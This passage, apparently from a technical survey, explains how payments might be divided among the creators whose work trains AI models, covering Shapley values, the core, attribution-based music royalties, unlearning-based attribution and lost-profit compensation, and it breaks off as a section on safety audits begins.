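Filtering may work only for precise knowledge. Other researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how many documents a model can learn each thing from. A technical fact comes from few documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

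## How should payment be divided among the people whose work trained a model?

The best-known answer is to pay contributors in proportion to their Shapley values. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount their work adds to the model's value, over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. Calculating it exactly requires comparing models trained on every combination of the contributors' works. Unlearning needs only one such comparison, between the unlearned model and one trained without the forget set.

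### Why leave-one-out effects cannot set the payments

Suppose the developer earns one dollar from an answer that states the fact in P and Q. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the leave-one-out effects of P and Q are both zero, so the only two people who supplied the fact would get nothing, just like R's author. In the smooth version, those two people would earn about 5 cents each, and the developer would keep about 90 cents.

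Leave-one-out effects can also add up to more money than there is to divide. If P held the first half of a recipe and Q the second, and users paid a dollar for the whole recipe but nothing for half, removing either text would lose the dollar, so the two effects would add up to two dollars.

In both the all-or-nothing and recipe cases, the group removal effect of P and Q is one dollar. That is the right total for the pair, but it doesn't show how to divide the dollar between them.

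### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 as a general way to divide the gains from cooperation. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ contributors, and let $v(S)$ be the value of a model trained only on the works of a group $S$. Contributor $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\\|S|=k}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

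The term in square brackets is what $i$ adds by joining the group $S$. The inner sum and the binomial coefficient average this over all groups of size $k$. The outer sum averages over sizes, from the empty group to the group of everyone else. Leave-one-out uses only the largest size.

P adds 1 if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds 0 after Q and 1 after R, an average of one half. If it comes third, it adds 0. P's Shapley value is therefore $(1+\tfrac12+0)/3=\tfrac12$. Q's is also one half, and R's is zero because R never adds anything. The two halves of the recipe also get 50 cents each, although each half adds value only when the other is already present.

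The case for the formula rests on four axioms, or requirements, that Shapley showed no other rule can satisfy together:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to the total value.
- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same payment.
- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: dividing the value of two answers separately and adding up the payments gives the same result as dividing their combined value.

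The first three axioms determine the payments in the three-document example. R gets nothing, P and Q get equal amounts, and the payments add up to one dollar. Linearity has more to do with consistent bookkeeping than with fairness, and it is the axiom that some alternatives omit.

### A royalty for each generated work

The axioms apply to any $v$, so someone has to choose a measure of value. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose one for individual pictures and texts. Their contributors are copyright owners, each with a whole collection of works. When the deployed model generates a work $x$, they measure how likely a model trained on only some owners' collections would have been to generate the same work:

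$$v(S;x)=\log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)}$$

Here $p_S(x)$ is the probability or probability density of $x$ under a model trained on the collections in $S$, given the user's prompt. $p_\emptyset(x)$ is the same quantity for a baseline model, such as one trained only on public-domain data. Owner $i$'s royalty share is

$$\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi_j}$$

with any negative Shapley value replaced by zero.

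Suppose that a baseline model would generate a certain sentence once in a million attempts. Adding a novelist's books raises this to once in 1,000, adding a journalist's articles raises it to once in 10,000, and adding both raises it to once in 100. If we measure value as the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the probability rises, the books have a value of 3, the articles 2, and both together 4. The novelist adds 3 by joining first and 2 by joining second, so their Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The journalist adds 2 by joining first and 1 by joining second, so theirs is 1.5. Dividing royalties in proportion to these values gives the novelist 62.5% and the journalist 37.5%.

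If $v$ were the increase in probability itself, the shares would be about 55% and 45%. Both divisions satisfy the axioms, so choosing between them needs another justification. Wang and colleagues favor the logarithm because developers train many generative models to maximize it. They describe it as a stand-in for the unknown revenue that each combination of owners would have earned.

One test of the royalty share took an image generator trained on other artists and fine-tuned it on different combinations of paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The largest share went to the artist whose style the image resembled. In a similar test on a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts received the highest value, and a collection of medical papers also received a high value. Wikipedia received a small positive value, and a collection of European Parliament proceedings received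 a negative one. These results are plausible, but they can't show that the exact amounts are fair.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on logos from Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, then asked it for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL. The four owners received nearly equal shares, which the researchers count as a success because no owner profited unduly. But the shares always add up to 100%, so the owners would together receive as much money for these logos as for one that drew heavily on their data. A scheme could avoid this by paying a smaller total royalty when the owners' data together contributes little to the output.

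### Who counts as one contributor?

Treating each collection as a single contributor saves a lot of training. Four collections of 30 images each can be combined in 16 ways, whereas their 120 images can be combined in $2^{120}$ ways. However, *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an owner can often earn more by splitting one collection between several companies.

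Suppose one unit of data is worth 8, two are worth 12, three are worth 14 and four are worth 15. Companies A and B hold two units each. Whichever joins first adds 12 and the other adds 3, so each has a Shapley value of 7.5, the average over the two orders.

Now B splits into two companies with one unit each. A is equally likely to join first, second or last:

- Joining first, A adds 12.
- Joining second, after one of B's companies, A adds $14-8=6$.
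- Joining last, A adds $15-12=3$.

| Arrangement | A receives | B's owners receive |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are one contributor each | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| B splits into two companies | 7 | 8 |
| Every unit is a separate contributor | 7.5 | 7.5 |

A now averages 7, leaving 8 for B's two companies, although the data haven't changed. A could split too, and each owner would then get 7.5 again but have more companies to run.

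The last row of the table also shows the remedy, which is to pay each company the sum of its units' Shapley values. By symmetry, each of the four units has a value of 3.75, so A gets 7.5 however B organizes itself. Lee and colleagues call this sum the faithful group Shapley value.

Splitting does not always pay. Lee and colleagues prove that it raises the owner's expected total if the data come at random from one source and the expected gains from extra data shrink by less and less. If $g_s$ is the expected gain from adding one unit to $s$ units, the condition for every $s$ is

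$$g_s-g_{s+1}>g_{s+1}-g_{s+2}$$

Under this condition, which economists call prudence, the gains from extra data fall steeply at first and then more slowly. In the example, successive units add 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the gains fall by 4, then 2, then 1. If they added 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, the gains would fall by the same amount each time, and B would get 5 whether it split or not. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't make splitting profitable. Lee and colleagues argue that machine learning often meets the stronger condition, because performance levels off as more data of the same kind is added. In a small test with two equal sets of artificial data, splitting one set into more and more parts reduced the value of the other.

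Their faithfulness axiom rules this out by requiring that a group's value stay the same however the other data are grouped. They add it to versions of Shapley's four axioms that account for the individual data points within each group, then prove that only the sum of individual Shapley values satisfies all five. The main idea of the proof is to start with every data point as its own group, so that Shapley's theorem fixes each point's value, and then combine some points into one group while leaving the rest separate. The remaining points keep their values by faithfulness. Efficiency then requires that the new group receive whatever is left, which is the sum of its members' values.

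Lee and colleagues tested the two rules on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They fine-tuned it on 30 logos from each of the same four brands, then repeated the calculation with Google's and Sprite's images each split into groups of 20 and 10. Under the ordinary royalty share, splitting the images substantially increased the combined payments to Google and Sprite, which received larger shares than Vodafone even for Vodafone logos. The faithful shares stayed about the same.

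That stability is partly guaranteed by definition, because the same 30 values have the same sum no matter who owns which part. The test mainly indicates that approximation errors did not hide the stability. Even for this, the evidence is thin, because the figures come from a single experiment with a sample size of two. Lee and colleagues could not easily use more samples because each took nearly 30 hours to compute.

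The remedy also depends on a fixed list of data points. If owners can choose whether to register a book as one item or as twenty chapters, they can still increase their payment by splitting it.

### Earning more by copying

If each owner is paid the sum of their data points' individual values, an owner can earn more by adding copies. If P's author registers a second copy of P under another name, there are three interchangeable texts, each worth a third of a dollar, so P's author gets 67 cents and Q's author gets 33. With ten copies of P in all, P's author would get 91 cents.

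*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that this kind of copying never lowers the copier's total Shapley value, assuming that returns diminish and that a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. Whichever copy joins first gets the credit, and the first of two copies tends to join earlier than a single original would, and so adds more. In the paper's example, a contributor adds 3 alone, 2 on average when joining one of two others, and 1 when joining both. The contributor's Shapley value is the average of these amounts, 2. After the contributor makes one copy, the weights change from one third each to one half, one third and one sixth, and the total rises to $7/3$.

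An experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) shows the same effect in a trained model. One party supplied images of the digits 0 and 8, and another supplied images of 2 and 8 along with up to four copies of its dataset. When accuracy was the measure of value, the copying party's combined Shapley value rose with each copy and the other party's fell, but a redesigned measure of value removed the gain from copying.

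The Banzhaf value is another possible defense. It averages what a contributor adds over all groups of the others, giving every group equal weight whatever its size:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Han and colleagues prove that making one copy leaves the copier's total Banzhaf value unchanged. But Banzhaf values don't have to add up to the total value, which weakens this protection when a fixed sum is being shared. P and Q each start with a Banzhaf value of one half. After P's author adds a copy, each of the three texts has a value of one quarter, so P's author still has one half in total but Q's author has only one quarter. If the developer divides one dollar in proportion to these values, P's author gets 67 cents, as under the Shapley rule. Wang and colleagues point out that research on copying has studied the values themselves,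 whereas the royalties in their own scheme depend on ratios.

The simplest defense is to remove duplicates before calculating payments, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but this doesn't settle who should be paid for the remaining copy. If Q's author plagiarized P, the Shapley value would still give the plagiarist 50 cents of the dollar that P's author would otherwise have earned. The formula measures only how much a text contributes to a model, so someone has to establish separately who wrote it and who holds the rights. Plagiarists could also evade a duplicate search by rewording the text. Lee and colleagues say that protecting against copying in general, while keeping the protection against splitting, is an open problem.

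Developers, like owners, can have an incentive to shift credit. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) shows that attribution-based pay can reward developers for moving credit from authors to copyright-free data.

### Paying for engineering and computing

The efficiency axiom requires the listed contributors' shares to add up to the whole value. If the list contains only data owners, nothing is left for the people who designed the model or paid for the computers. A developer could keep part of the revenue and use Shapley values to divide the rest, but the axioms would not determine how much the developer should keep.

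Wang and colleagues suggest counting the developer as a contributor too. Any group without the developer has a value of zero, because nobody in it can train the model. In the three-document example, the developer adds the full dollar when it joins after at least one of P and Q. This happens in two thirds of the orders, so the developer gets about 67 cents, and P and Q get about 17 cents each. If P were the only text with the fact, its author and the developer would get 50 cents each.

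These amounts depend on how easily the others could replace each party, not on the developer's costs, so a developer who spent a billion dollars on training would get the same share as one who spent a thousand. Competition would change the amounts. If there were two interchangeable developers, each developer and each writer would get 25 cents. Wang and colleagues call their work on this preliminary.

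Including the developer can also change the incentive to split. In the example with units of data, the developer would get 9 and companies A and B would get 3 each. If B split into two companies, they would get 2.83 between them, and the developer's payment would rise to 9.42.

### Models trained on almost nothing

The Shapley value gives the same weight to every group size, including the smallest. With three contributors, a third of the weight in each person's value goes to what their work adds when nobody else has joined. But a language model trained on a single document can't write a sensible answer, so $v$ has no useful meaning for a group that small. Some statistical methods don't work at all below a minimum amount of data.

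Wang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model that already works. Lee and colleagues propose setting a minimum dataset size and padding smaller datasets with uninformative examples. For a classifier, these could be real inputs with randomly shuffled labels. A group with very little data then has about the same value as one with none, and the Shapley formula doesn't change. Using the Banzhaf value instead would give less total weight to the smallest groups, but it would give up the efficiency axiom.

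Starting from a working model makes the payments depend on what that model has already learned. If the public-domain data also contain the fact in P and Q, neither text adds anything, so neither author is paid. That may be reasonable, since the developer could have gotten the fact for free. But whoever chooses the starting data partly decides who gets paid, so a developer shouldn't make that choice alone.

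### Payments that no group would reject

The core, another idea from cooperative game theory, is the set of payments that give every group at least as much as it could have earned alone. If $u_i$ is contributor $i$'s payment, the payments must add up to $v(N)$ and satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in S}u_i\ge v(S)\quad\text{for every group } S$$

*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) describes payments in the core as plausible for a competitive market, because they compensate each group for its market value. It also cites behavioral evidence that the core is a better predictor than the Shapley value of how people divide money.

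Duplicates can make the core empty. P could have earned the whole dollar without Q, and Q could have earned it without P, so each would have to receive a dollar, but there is only one dollar to divide. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) notes that when value is all or nothing, the core is non-empty only if some contributor is indispensable. If contributors add more as the group grows, as the two halves of the recipe do, *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) reports that the core is never empty and always contains the Shapley value.

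When the core is empty, one can use the least core, which minimizes the largest shortfall of any group. For P and Q, this again means 50 cents each, which is 50 cents less than each author could have earned alone. According to *Data Banzhaf* (2022), the least core does not satisfy the linearity axiom. In the example with companies A and B, it improves on the group Shapley value because A must still get 7.5 after B splits. But an author can still gain by copying. If P's author adds a copy, each of the three texts gets a third of a dollar, so P's author again collects 67 cents.

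Harris and colleagues calculated approximate least-core payments for web pages that a language model reads while answering a question. This is much easier than valuing training data, because leaving out a page takes another query instead of another training run. But with 32 pages per question, one version of their method underpaid the worst-off 1% of page groups by at least 64% of the total value on one dataset and 47% on another. Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the model's answers, but overlap between pages also makes large shortfalls unavoidable.

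### Payments that bring in new work

All of these rules divide the value of works the developer already has. A platform that wants to attract new work has a different problem, because people can refuse to take part. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform with a fixed budget and contributors who each know their own costs. It gives a case in which Shapley payments lead to no stable outcome, because no matter who has joined, at least one person would do better by joining or leaving.

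A payment based on leave-one-out effects always has a stable outcome in their model, provided that returns diminish and each person's cost is below the budget. A contributor who has joined group $S$ receives a share of the budget equal to

$$\frac{v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})}{v(S)}$$

If each person's cost is a small part of the budget, any stable outcome gives the platform at least about half the value it could have obtained if it had known everyone's costs in advance.

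Under this rule, if P's and Q's authors both joined, neither would be paid, so one would withdraw and the other would collect the whole budget. The rule is a sensible way to buy texts that their owners can still withhold, because the platform needs the fact only once, but a poor way to compensate two writers whose texts a developer has already used, since neither can withdraw.

The total amount to be divided also affects what people create. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) model a powerful AI company that buys work from individual creators. Even with strong copyright, the company pays too little to encourage the best level of effort, and the shortfall is worst for the most original creators because the company prefers representative data. They propose that an intermediary bargain on behalf of all the creators and divide the royalties using weights inspired by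 the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to very large numbers of small contributors. This restores the incentive to produce original work in their model, which assumes that the intermediary knows how much each creator contributes.

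## Are attribution scores accurate enough to pay people by?

Researchers have checked attribution scores against retraining in generated music. For almost every creator there, current scores are not accurate enough to set royalties. Payment is harder than debugging because an engineer looking for a bad training example needs only a good ranking, while setting payments requires knowing how much each person contributed.

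Suppose three musicians' catalogs contributed to a generated song in the ratio 3:2:1, and the song earned $600. An attribution method gives them scores of 9, 4 and 1. The ranking is correct, but dividing the money in proportion to the scores pays the musicians $386, $171 and $43 instead of $300, $200 and $100. Errors like this are common. In tests by Koh, Ang and colleagues, influence functions ranked groups of similar examples almost correctly but badly underestimated their effects. Underestimating everyone's contribution by the same factor wouldn't change how a fixed sum is divided. But influence functions are least accurate for data with near-copies elsewhere in the training set, so paying by their scores would underpay some people more than others.

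### A royalty rate that depends on accuracy

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, work out how a music platform might pay people when it knows that its scores are inaccurate. The platform trains a music generator on many catalogs and offers each creator a fixed fee plus a royalty. A "creator" here is whoever holds the rights, which may be a record label. The payment for a period such as a month is

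$$f + \rho\,\hat{a}\,\pi$$

where $f$ is the fee, $\rho$ is a royalty rate between 0 and 1, $\hat{a}$ is the catalog's attribution score and $\pi$ is the platform's revenue. The score is an estimate of the true contribution, $a^*$, which is the group removal effect of the whole catalog.

Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of the score by its informativeness,

$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{a},a^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{a})}$$

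Informativeness is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the true contribution from the score. If a score one point above average goes with a true contribution 0.3 points above average, the informativeness is 0.3. When the score is the true contribution plus independent noise, informativeness lies between 0 and 1 and equals $s/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the noise).

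The royalty rate is then

$$\rho^*=\frac{\mathcal{I}}{\alpha}\quad\text{(kept between 0 and 1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the creator's risk aversion, a number that is higher for people who more strongly prefer steady payments. In one illustration, a reggae catalog has an informativeness of 0.755. With a risk aversion of 2, the rate is about 0.378, so the creator receives about 38 cents of each dollar that the score credits to the catalog, plus the fixed fee. A classical catalog with an informativeness of 0.209 would get about 10 cents.

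The rule comes from choosing $\rho$ to maximize

$$\rho\,\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{a}\pi,\,a^*\pi)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\rho^2\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat{a}\pi)$$

The first term rewards payments that rise and fall with the true contribution, and the second penalizes payments that fluctuate. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathcal{I}/\alpha$.

$\alpha$ is hard to interpret because it also appears in the formula for the creator's preferences, where its size depends on the unit of currency. A creator whose risk aversion is 2 when the platform counts in dollars has a risk aversion of 0.02 when it counts in cents. The rule would then raise the reggae musician's royalty rate from 0.378 to the maximum of 1, although only the unit has changed. It makes more sense to read $\alpha$ as the creator's dislike of risk relative to how much the contract's designer cares about matching payments to contributions,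 so setting it to 2 makes an assumption about both.

### Why a profit-seeking platform would pay a flat fee

Someone has to care about that match for its own sake, because a platform that cares only about profit would not offer a royalty at all. Let $\bar{U}$ be what the creator could earn without joining the platform. The creator joins only if the contract is worth at least that much to them, so a platform that pays no more than it must has an expected profit of

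$$\mathbb{E}[\pi a^*]-\bar{U}-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\rho^2\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat{a}\pi)$$

The last term is the extra money the creator wants for bearing risk. It is zero when $\rho=0$ and grows with the royalty rate. Suppose a musician would accept a guaranteed $1,000 a month, but would want an average of $1,050 if the pay depended on a fluctuating score. The platform gets the same music either way, so it offers the guaranteed $1,000.

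This result would hold even with perfect scores, because a catalog's true contribution varies from one period to the next and a perfect score would vary with it. More accurate attribution alone would therefore not make such a platform switch to royalties. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a regulator, an auditor or a platform with other aims might value payments that match contribution.

In this model, a creator's average payment is $\bar{U}$ plus compensation for risk, whatever the split between fee and royalty. Two musicians who could earn the same elsewhere therefore get about the same average pay, even if one contributes ten times as much to the generator. Payments based on Shapley values would differ greatly between them.

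The generator can also reduce $\bar{U}$. Zhang and colleagues assume that as more catalogs join and the model improves, generated music replaces some of what each creator sells independently. If a musician's independent income falls from $1,000 to $600 a month because other musicians have licensed their catalogs, the platform can offer this musician $600. Each license the platform buys can therefore make the next one cheaper, and musicians who refuse to license still lose sales.

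Royalties look better if they encourage people to make better music. In an extension of the model, creators choose how much effort to put in. The benefit from effort is greatest at a royalty rate of about 0.98 in the illustration, compared with a rate of at most 0.378 under the original rule. But the extension assumes that the scores are right on average, and a royalty cannot encourage effort on a song that someone has already recorded.

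### Tests on musicians' catalogs

Zhang and colleagues measured how informative real attribution scores are by fine-tuning Stable Audio Open, a music generator, on 475 tracks from 22 artists. They repeated the fine-tuning 22 times, leaving out all of a different artist's tracks each time. They then generated 200 pieces of audio with the model fine-tuned on all 22 artists. They measured an artist's true contribution to each piece as how much higher the loss was in the model fine-tuned without that artist. They compared these contributions with scores from two attribution methods, EK-FAC and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models.

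| Result | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the true contributions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average linear correlation with the true contributions | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Median change in score per unit of true contribution, ignoring sign | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Catalogs with the wrong sign | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Catalogs with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The correlations compare the 22 artists for one piece of audio at a time. The rank correlation was 0.05, so even the order of the artists was close to random. The linear correlation was somewhat higher, which can happen when a few catalogs with large effects stand out and the order of the others is mostly noise.

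A wrong sign means an artist's score tended to be higher for the pieces that the artist's music had helped less. A royalty based on that score would pay the artist most for the wrong pieces, so the rule sets the rate to zero. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because for most artists 200 pieces were too few to tell whether the correlation between score and true contribution was positive or negative. If the scores had contained no information, about 11 of the 22 would have had the wrong sign, so both methods' scores did contain some.

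The choice of attribution method could decide whether an artist gets a royalty. Only a classical catalog of 31 tracks ever had a score precise enough to justify one, and only with D-TRAK and a risk aversion of 1 or less. With EK-FAC, the same kind of score had the wrong sign for that catalog.

The two methods also produced scores on very different scales. The average true contribution was 0.0042, which corresponds to a score of about 33 at EK-FAC's median scale and 0.02 at D-TRAK's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods with the same rank correlation can lead to very different contracts, but their own rule removes much of this problem. Multiplying all of a catalog's scores by 1,000 divides the informativeness, and hence the royalty rate, by 1,000, so the payment stays the same unless the rate reaches its limit. However, the platform has to retrain without each catalog to find the informativeness,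 which the scores were supposed to make unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates written notes instead of sound. They fine-tuned it on melodies and harmonies from 100 artists, generated 500 pieces from each model, and tried TRAK and another gradient-based method, LoGra. LoGra did clearly better than TRAK, but neither was precise enough to justify a royalty for any of the artists. The typical signal-to-noise ratio was about a tenth of the level needed to justify one.

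For sound, the median signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 after Zhang and colleagues corrected the scales. That gives an informativeness of 0.048 and, with a risk aversion of 2, a royalty of about 2 cents on each credited dollar. They estimate that the ratio would have to be 25 to 40 times as high to close half the gap in benefits between the current scores and perfect ones.

The reference these tests use is imperfect. The full model generated the 200 pieces, so it has an advantage in predicting them. A second model trained on all 22 catalogs with different random choices would probably also have a slightly higher loss on them. The loss was higher without the artist in 97.6% of the comparisons, but with only one full model, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the missing music. Chance differences between the 22 other models would also lower the correlations, as they did in the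 concrete-strength experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues. The attribution methods may therefore be more accurate than these tests suggest, but a platform would have the same trouble proving it.

The tests also cover only the fine-tuning data. Stable Audio Open had already learned from other recordings, and nobody removed those, so the results don't show how well these methods could divide payments among the people whose recordings trained the original model.

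A platform may have little reason to improve its scores. Zhang and colleagues model several platforms that compete for exclusive licenses and offer royalties under their rule. A platform with the second-best scores earns nothing from improving them unless it overtakes the leader, because otherwise the leader still wins the catalog. A smaller improvement only raises the offer that the leader has to beat, so the leader pays the creator more.

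Accurate scores would also need protection from tampering. A creator who could report their own scores would gain by replacing each one with the average, which would remove the risk without changing the total. No contract of this form can prevent that, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that the platform calculate the scores under the supervision of an outside auditor, a collecting society or a regulator.

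### Replacing retraining with unlearning

A platform that has already trained one model without each catalog doesn't need separate attribution scores. It can keep those models and measure the loss on every new song with each of them. The expense lies in making the models. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, propose making them by unlearning instead. They start from the full model and, for each group of training images, fine-tune a copy to behave as though the group had been absent. The score for group $k$ and a generated image $x$ is

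$$E(x;\theta_{\text{full}})-E(x;\theta_{-k})$$

Here $\theta_{-k}$ is the copy that has unlearned group $k$. $E$ is the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the image and takes much less computation to find than the log probability itself. A positive score means the full model accounts for the image better than the unlearned copy does.

The fine-tuning aims to change the copy's predictions on the removed group while keeping its predictions on all the other images the same as the full model's. In a generator without text prompts, the method trains the copy to turn noisy versions of the group's images into a weighted mixture of the remaining images. In a generator with prompts, it redirects prompts for a removed artistic style toward the styles that remain.

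On CIFAR-10, this method was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group. It also identified the main contributing group more reliably than image similarity, gradient-based attribution or an earlier unlearning method that scores single images. Murata and colleagues used retrained models as the standard for these comparisons. In the tests on artistic styles, they retrained from a fixed, already trained model, so the retrained models retained anything that model had already learned about an artist.

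Finding the main group tests only how well the scores rank groups, and a payment scheme would also need the sizes of the differences to be right. The evidence lower bound could cause errors here. On CIFAR-10 it closely tracked a more exact calculation of the log probability, and the top groups stayed the same, but Murata and colleagues warn that the gap between the two can still distort the order of the lower-ranked groups. That hardly matters to someone looking for the main source of an image, but it matters for payment, because in a market with thousands of artists nearly everyone owed money is further down the list.

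The first aim of GUDA's fine-tuning, to discourage changes in the model's predictions on the other images, could also bias payments. Retraining without a group might change those predictions, especially if the group had taught the model something the two sets of images share. GUDA could therefore give too little credit to an artist whose work improved the model's pictures in other styles.

GUDA removes one group at a time, so two artists with interchangeable work could both get scores near zero, even if those scores perfectly matched the results of retraining. Calculating the artists' Shapley values would require a separate copy of the model for every combination of groups.

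### What existing schemes pay for

Existing ways of paying creators mostly don't use these measurements. The table compares some existing methods with the two kinds of payment that depend on a counterfactual.

| Payment | What the amount depends on | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-fee training license | Bargaining over a whole catalog | What each side could do without the deal |
| Music streaming royalty | How often people play a song | None |
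| Anthropic's settlement with authors | Which works the settlement covers | None |
| Royalty based on attribution | How much a catalog affects each output | A model trained without the catalog |
| Compensation for lost profits | How far a creator's profits have fallen | A world without the AI product |

According to Zhang and colleagues, licenses for training on music, where they exist, are usually flat fees for a catalog or a genre. Their model predicts this for a profit-seeking platform, though a simpler explanation is that a flat fee is easy to negotiate. Streaming services such as Spotify pay royalties based on plays, which they can count, but there is no similar record of how often a model used a song.

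Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and a federal court gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement pays per work, so a book that barely affected a model can earn as much as one that affected it a great deal. *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes these payments to statutory damages, which a US court can award for each infringed work without proof of loss. An author needs to show that the book is on the settlement's list, which is far easier than showing what the model learned from it.

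Uniform payments have a drawback when people can refuse them. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a platform offers every creator the same contract, those with the best alternatives will leave first. These are often the musicians with the most distinctive styles, who are the hardest to replace. The argument is weaker for a settlement over past copying, because the developer already has the books.

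All of these payments go to whoever holds the rights. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports that licensing under Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, which lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining, pays rights holders who may not be the authors. As alternatives, the Amsterdam paper considers an AI levy and residual rights that would leave authors with a claim to payment. Better attribution wouldn't solve this problem, because a precise score for a record label's catalog determines what the label receives, but the label's contracts determine how much of it reaches the musicians.

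In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose giving creators more bargaining power through a "learnright", a right to license work for AI training. They worry that artists with a distinctive style may find it almost impossible to sell new work once a generator can produce substitutes very cheaply. A license fee might not cover that loss, because the fee depends on what the developer would lose without the deal. If P and Q contain the same fact, P's author can't ask for much while the developer can buy Q cheaply, even if the finished model will put both authors out of business.

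### Paying for lost profits

The economist Joshua Gans, in *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, proposes paying for the loss directly. AI companies could train on whatever they wanted. Creators could not stop them, but a creator whose business suffered could claim

$$\text{profits if the AI had not existed}\;-\;\text{actual profits}$$

Gans restated the proposal in an October 2026 essay, *Permission to Learn*. According to Brinsa, the essay proposes limiting payment to losses above a threshold and ending statutory damages for copies made in training.

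Unlike all the earlier counterfactuals, this one removes the AI product instead of some training data, and it measures a creator's profits instead of a model's behavior. The amount therefore measures harm, which can be very different from the creator's contribution.

Suppose an illustrator earned $40,000 this year but would have earned $100,000 without image generators. If the generators had existed but no developer had trained on this illustrator's pictures, the illustrator would have earned $41,000, because the generators could have learned to make substitutes from other people's work. Gans's formula gives $60,000, the whole loss from image generators, but the use of the illustrator's own pictures caused only $1,000 of it. Neither figure measures how much the pictures added to the developers' revenue. The formula would also give $60,000 to an illustrator who lost the same amount but whose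 pictures no developer had used, so the law would need a separate rule about who may claim.

Measuring harm against a world without the model avoids the problem with duplicates. Suppose P's and Q's authors each lost $10 in sales because people now get the fact from the model. Removing P from the training data wouldn't bring back P's sales, since the model would still have learned the fact from Q. Without the model, both authors would have made those sales, so the developer owes each of them $10, even if the model's answers earned only a dollar. Gans accepts that the scheme works only if the losses are not large enough to ruin the AI company.

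The duplicate problem also arises when several companies sell similar products. If five image generators are interchangeable, removing any one leaves the illustrator's former clients with four others. Each company could correctly say that the illustrator would have lost the income anyway. A court would have to imagine all five generators gone and then divide the $60,000 among the companies, perhaps by Shapley value, which would be $12,000 each.

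Gans defends the scheme by pointing to the cost of bargaining. A large AI model learns from so many works that each one has little value alone, and nobody can tell in advance which creators it will harm. In the formal model in his paper, *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these transaction costs make negotiation impossible. Brinsa reports that in this formal model, paying compensation afterward can be better for society than either full copyright protection or none. But the formal model assumes that once the AI is in use, everyone learns the size of each creator's loss at no cost.

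Measuring a creator's loss could be harder than measuring their contribution, because a developer can, at least in principle, retrain a model without a catalog, but nobody can rerun a year of the illustration market without AI. A creator would have to hire an expert to estimate what would have happened, and may have lost the income needed to pay for one. Gans concedes that smaller creators may struggle to collect what they are owed, and suggests that catching the worst cases may be enough. The scheme would also need new legislation. Brinsa points out that courts could decide training is fair use before any such law passes, in which case developers would need neither to ask creators for permission nor to pay them.

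Evidence that AI reduced a creator's sales may not be enough under current US law either. When courts decide whether a use is fair, one factor they consider is its effect on the market for the original work. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026), the US Copyright Office and one judge have suggested that this could include a general loss of sales to AI output, even when no output resembles a particular work. The court in the authors' case against Anthropic rejected the idea. The law professor Christopher Yoo argues that a causal link between training and lost demand does not settle the question.

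A briefing from the European Parliament (2025) raises a more basic objection: copyright exists to encourage future work, not to insure the income from existing work. It cites evidence that creators produce less after learning that AI developers have used their work for training. On this view, the right comparison is between how much new work people would create with a payment and without one. An illustrator who lost $60,000 might need no payment if she would keep drawing anyway, while one who has lost nothing yet might need a promise of payment to start her next book.

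## How can a safety audit attribute a behavior instead of a single output?

An auditor can measure how often a model does something, such as giving dangerous advice, and estimate how much that rate would change if a set of data had been left out of training. A single dangerous reply may be a rare accident, and a model that passes a short test may still give dangerous replies to a few users in every thousand.

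### The auditor's estimand

Let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives harmful replies at the rate

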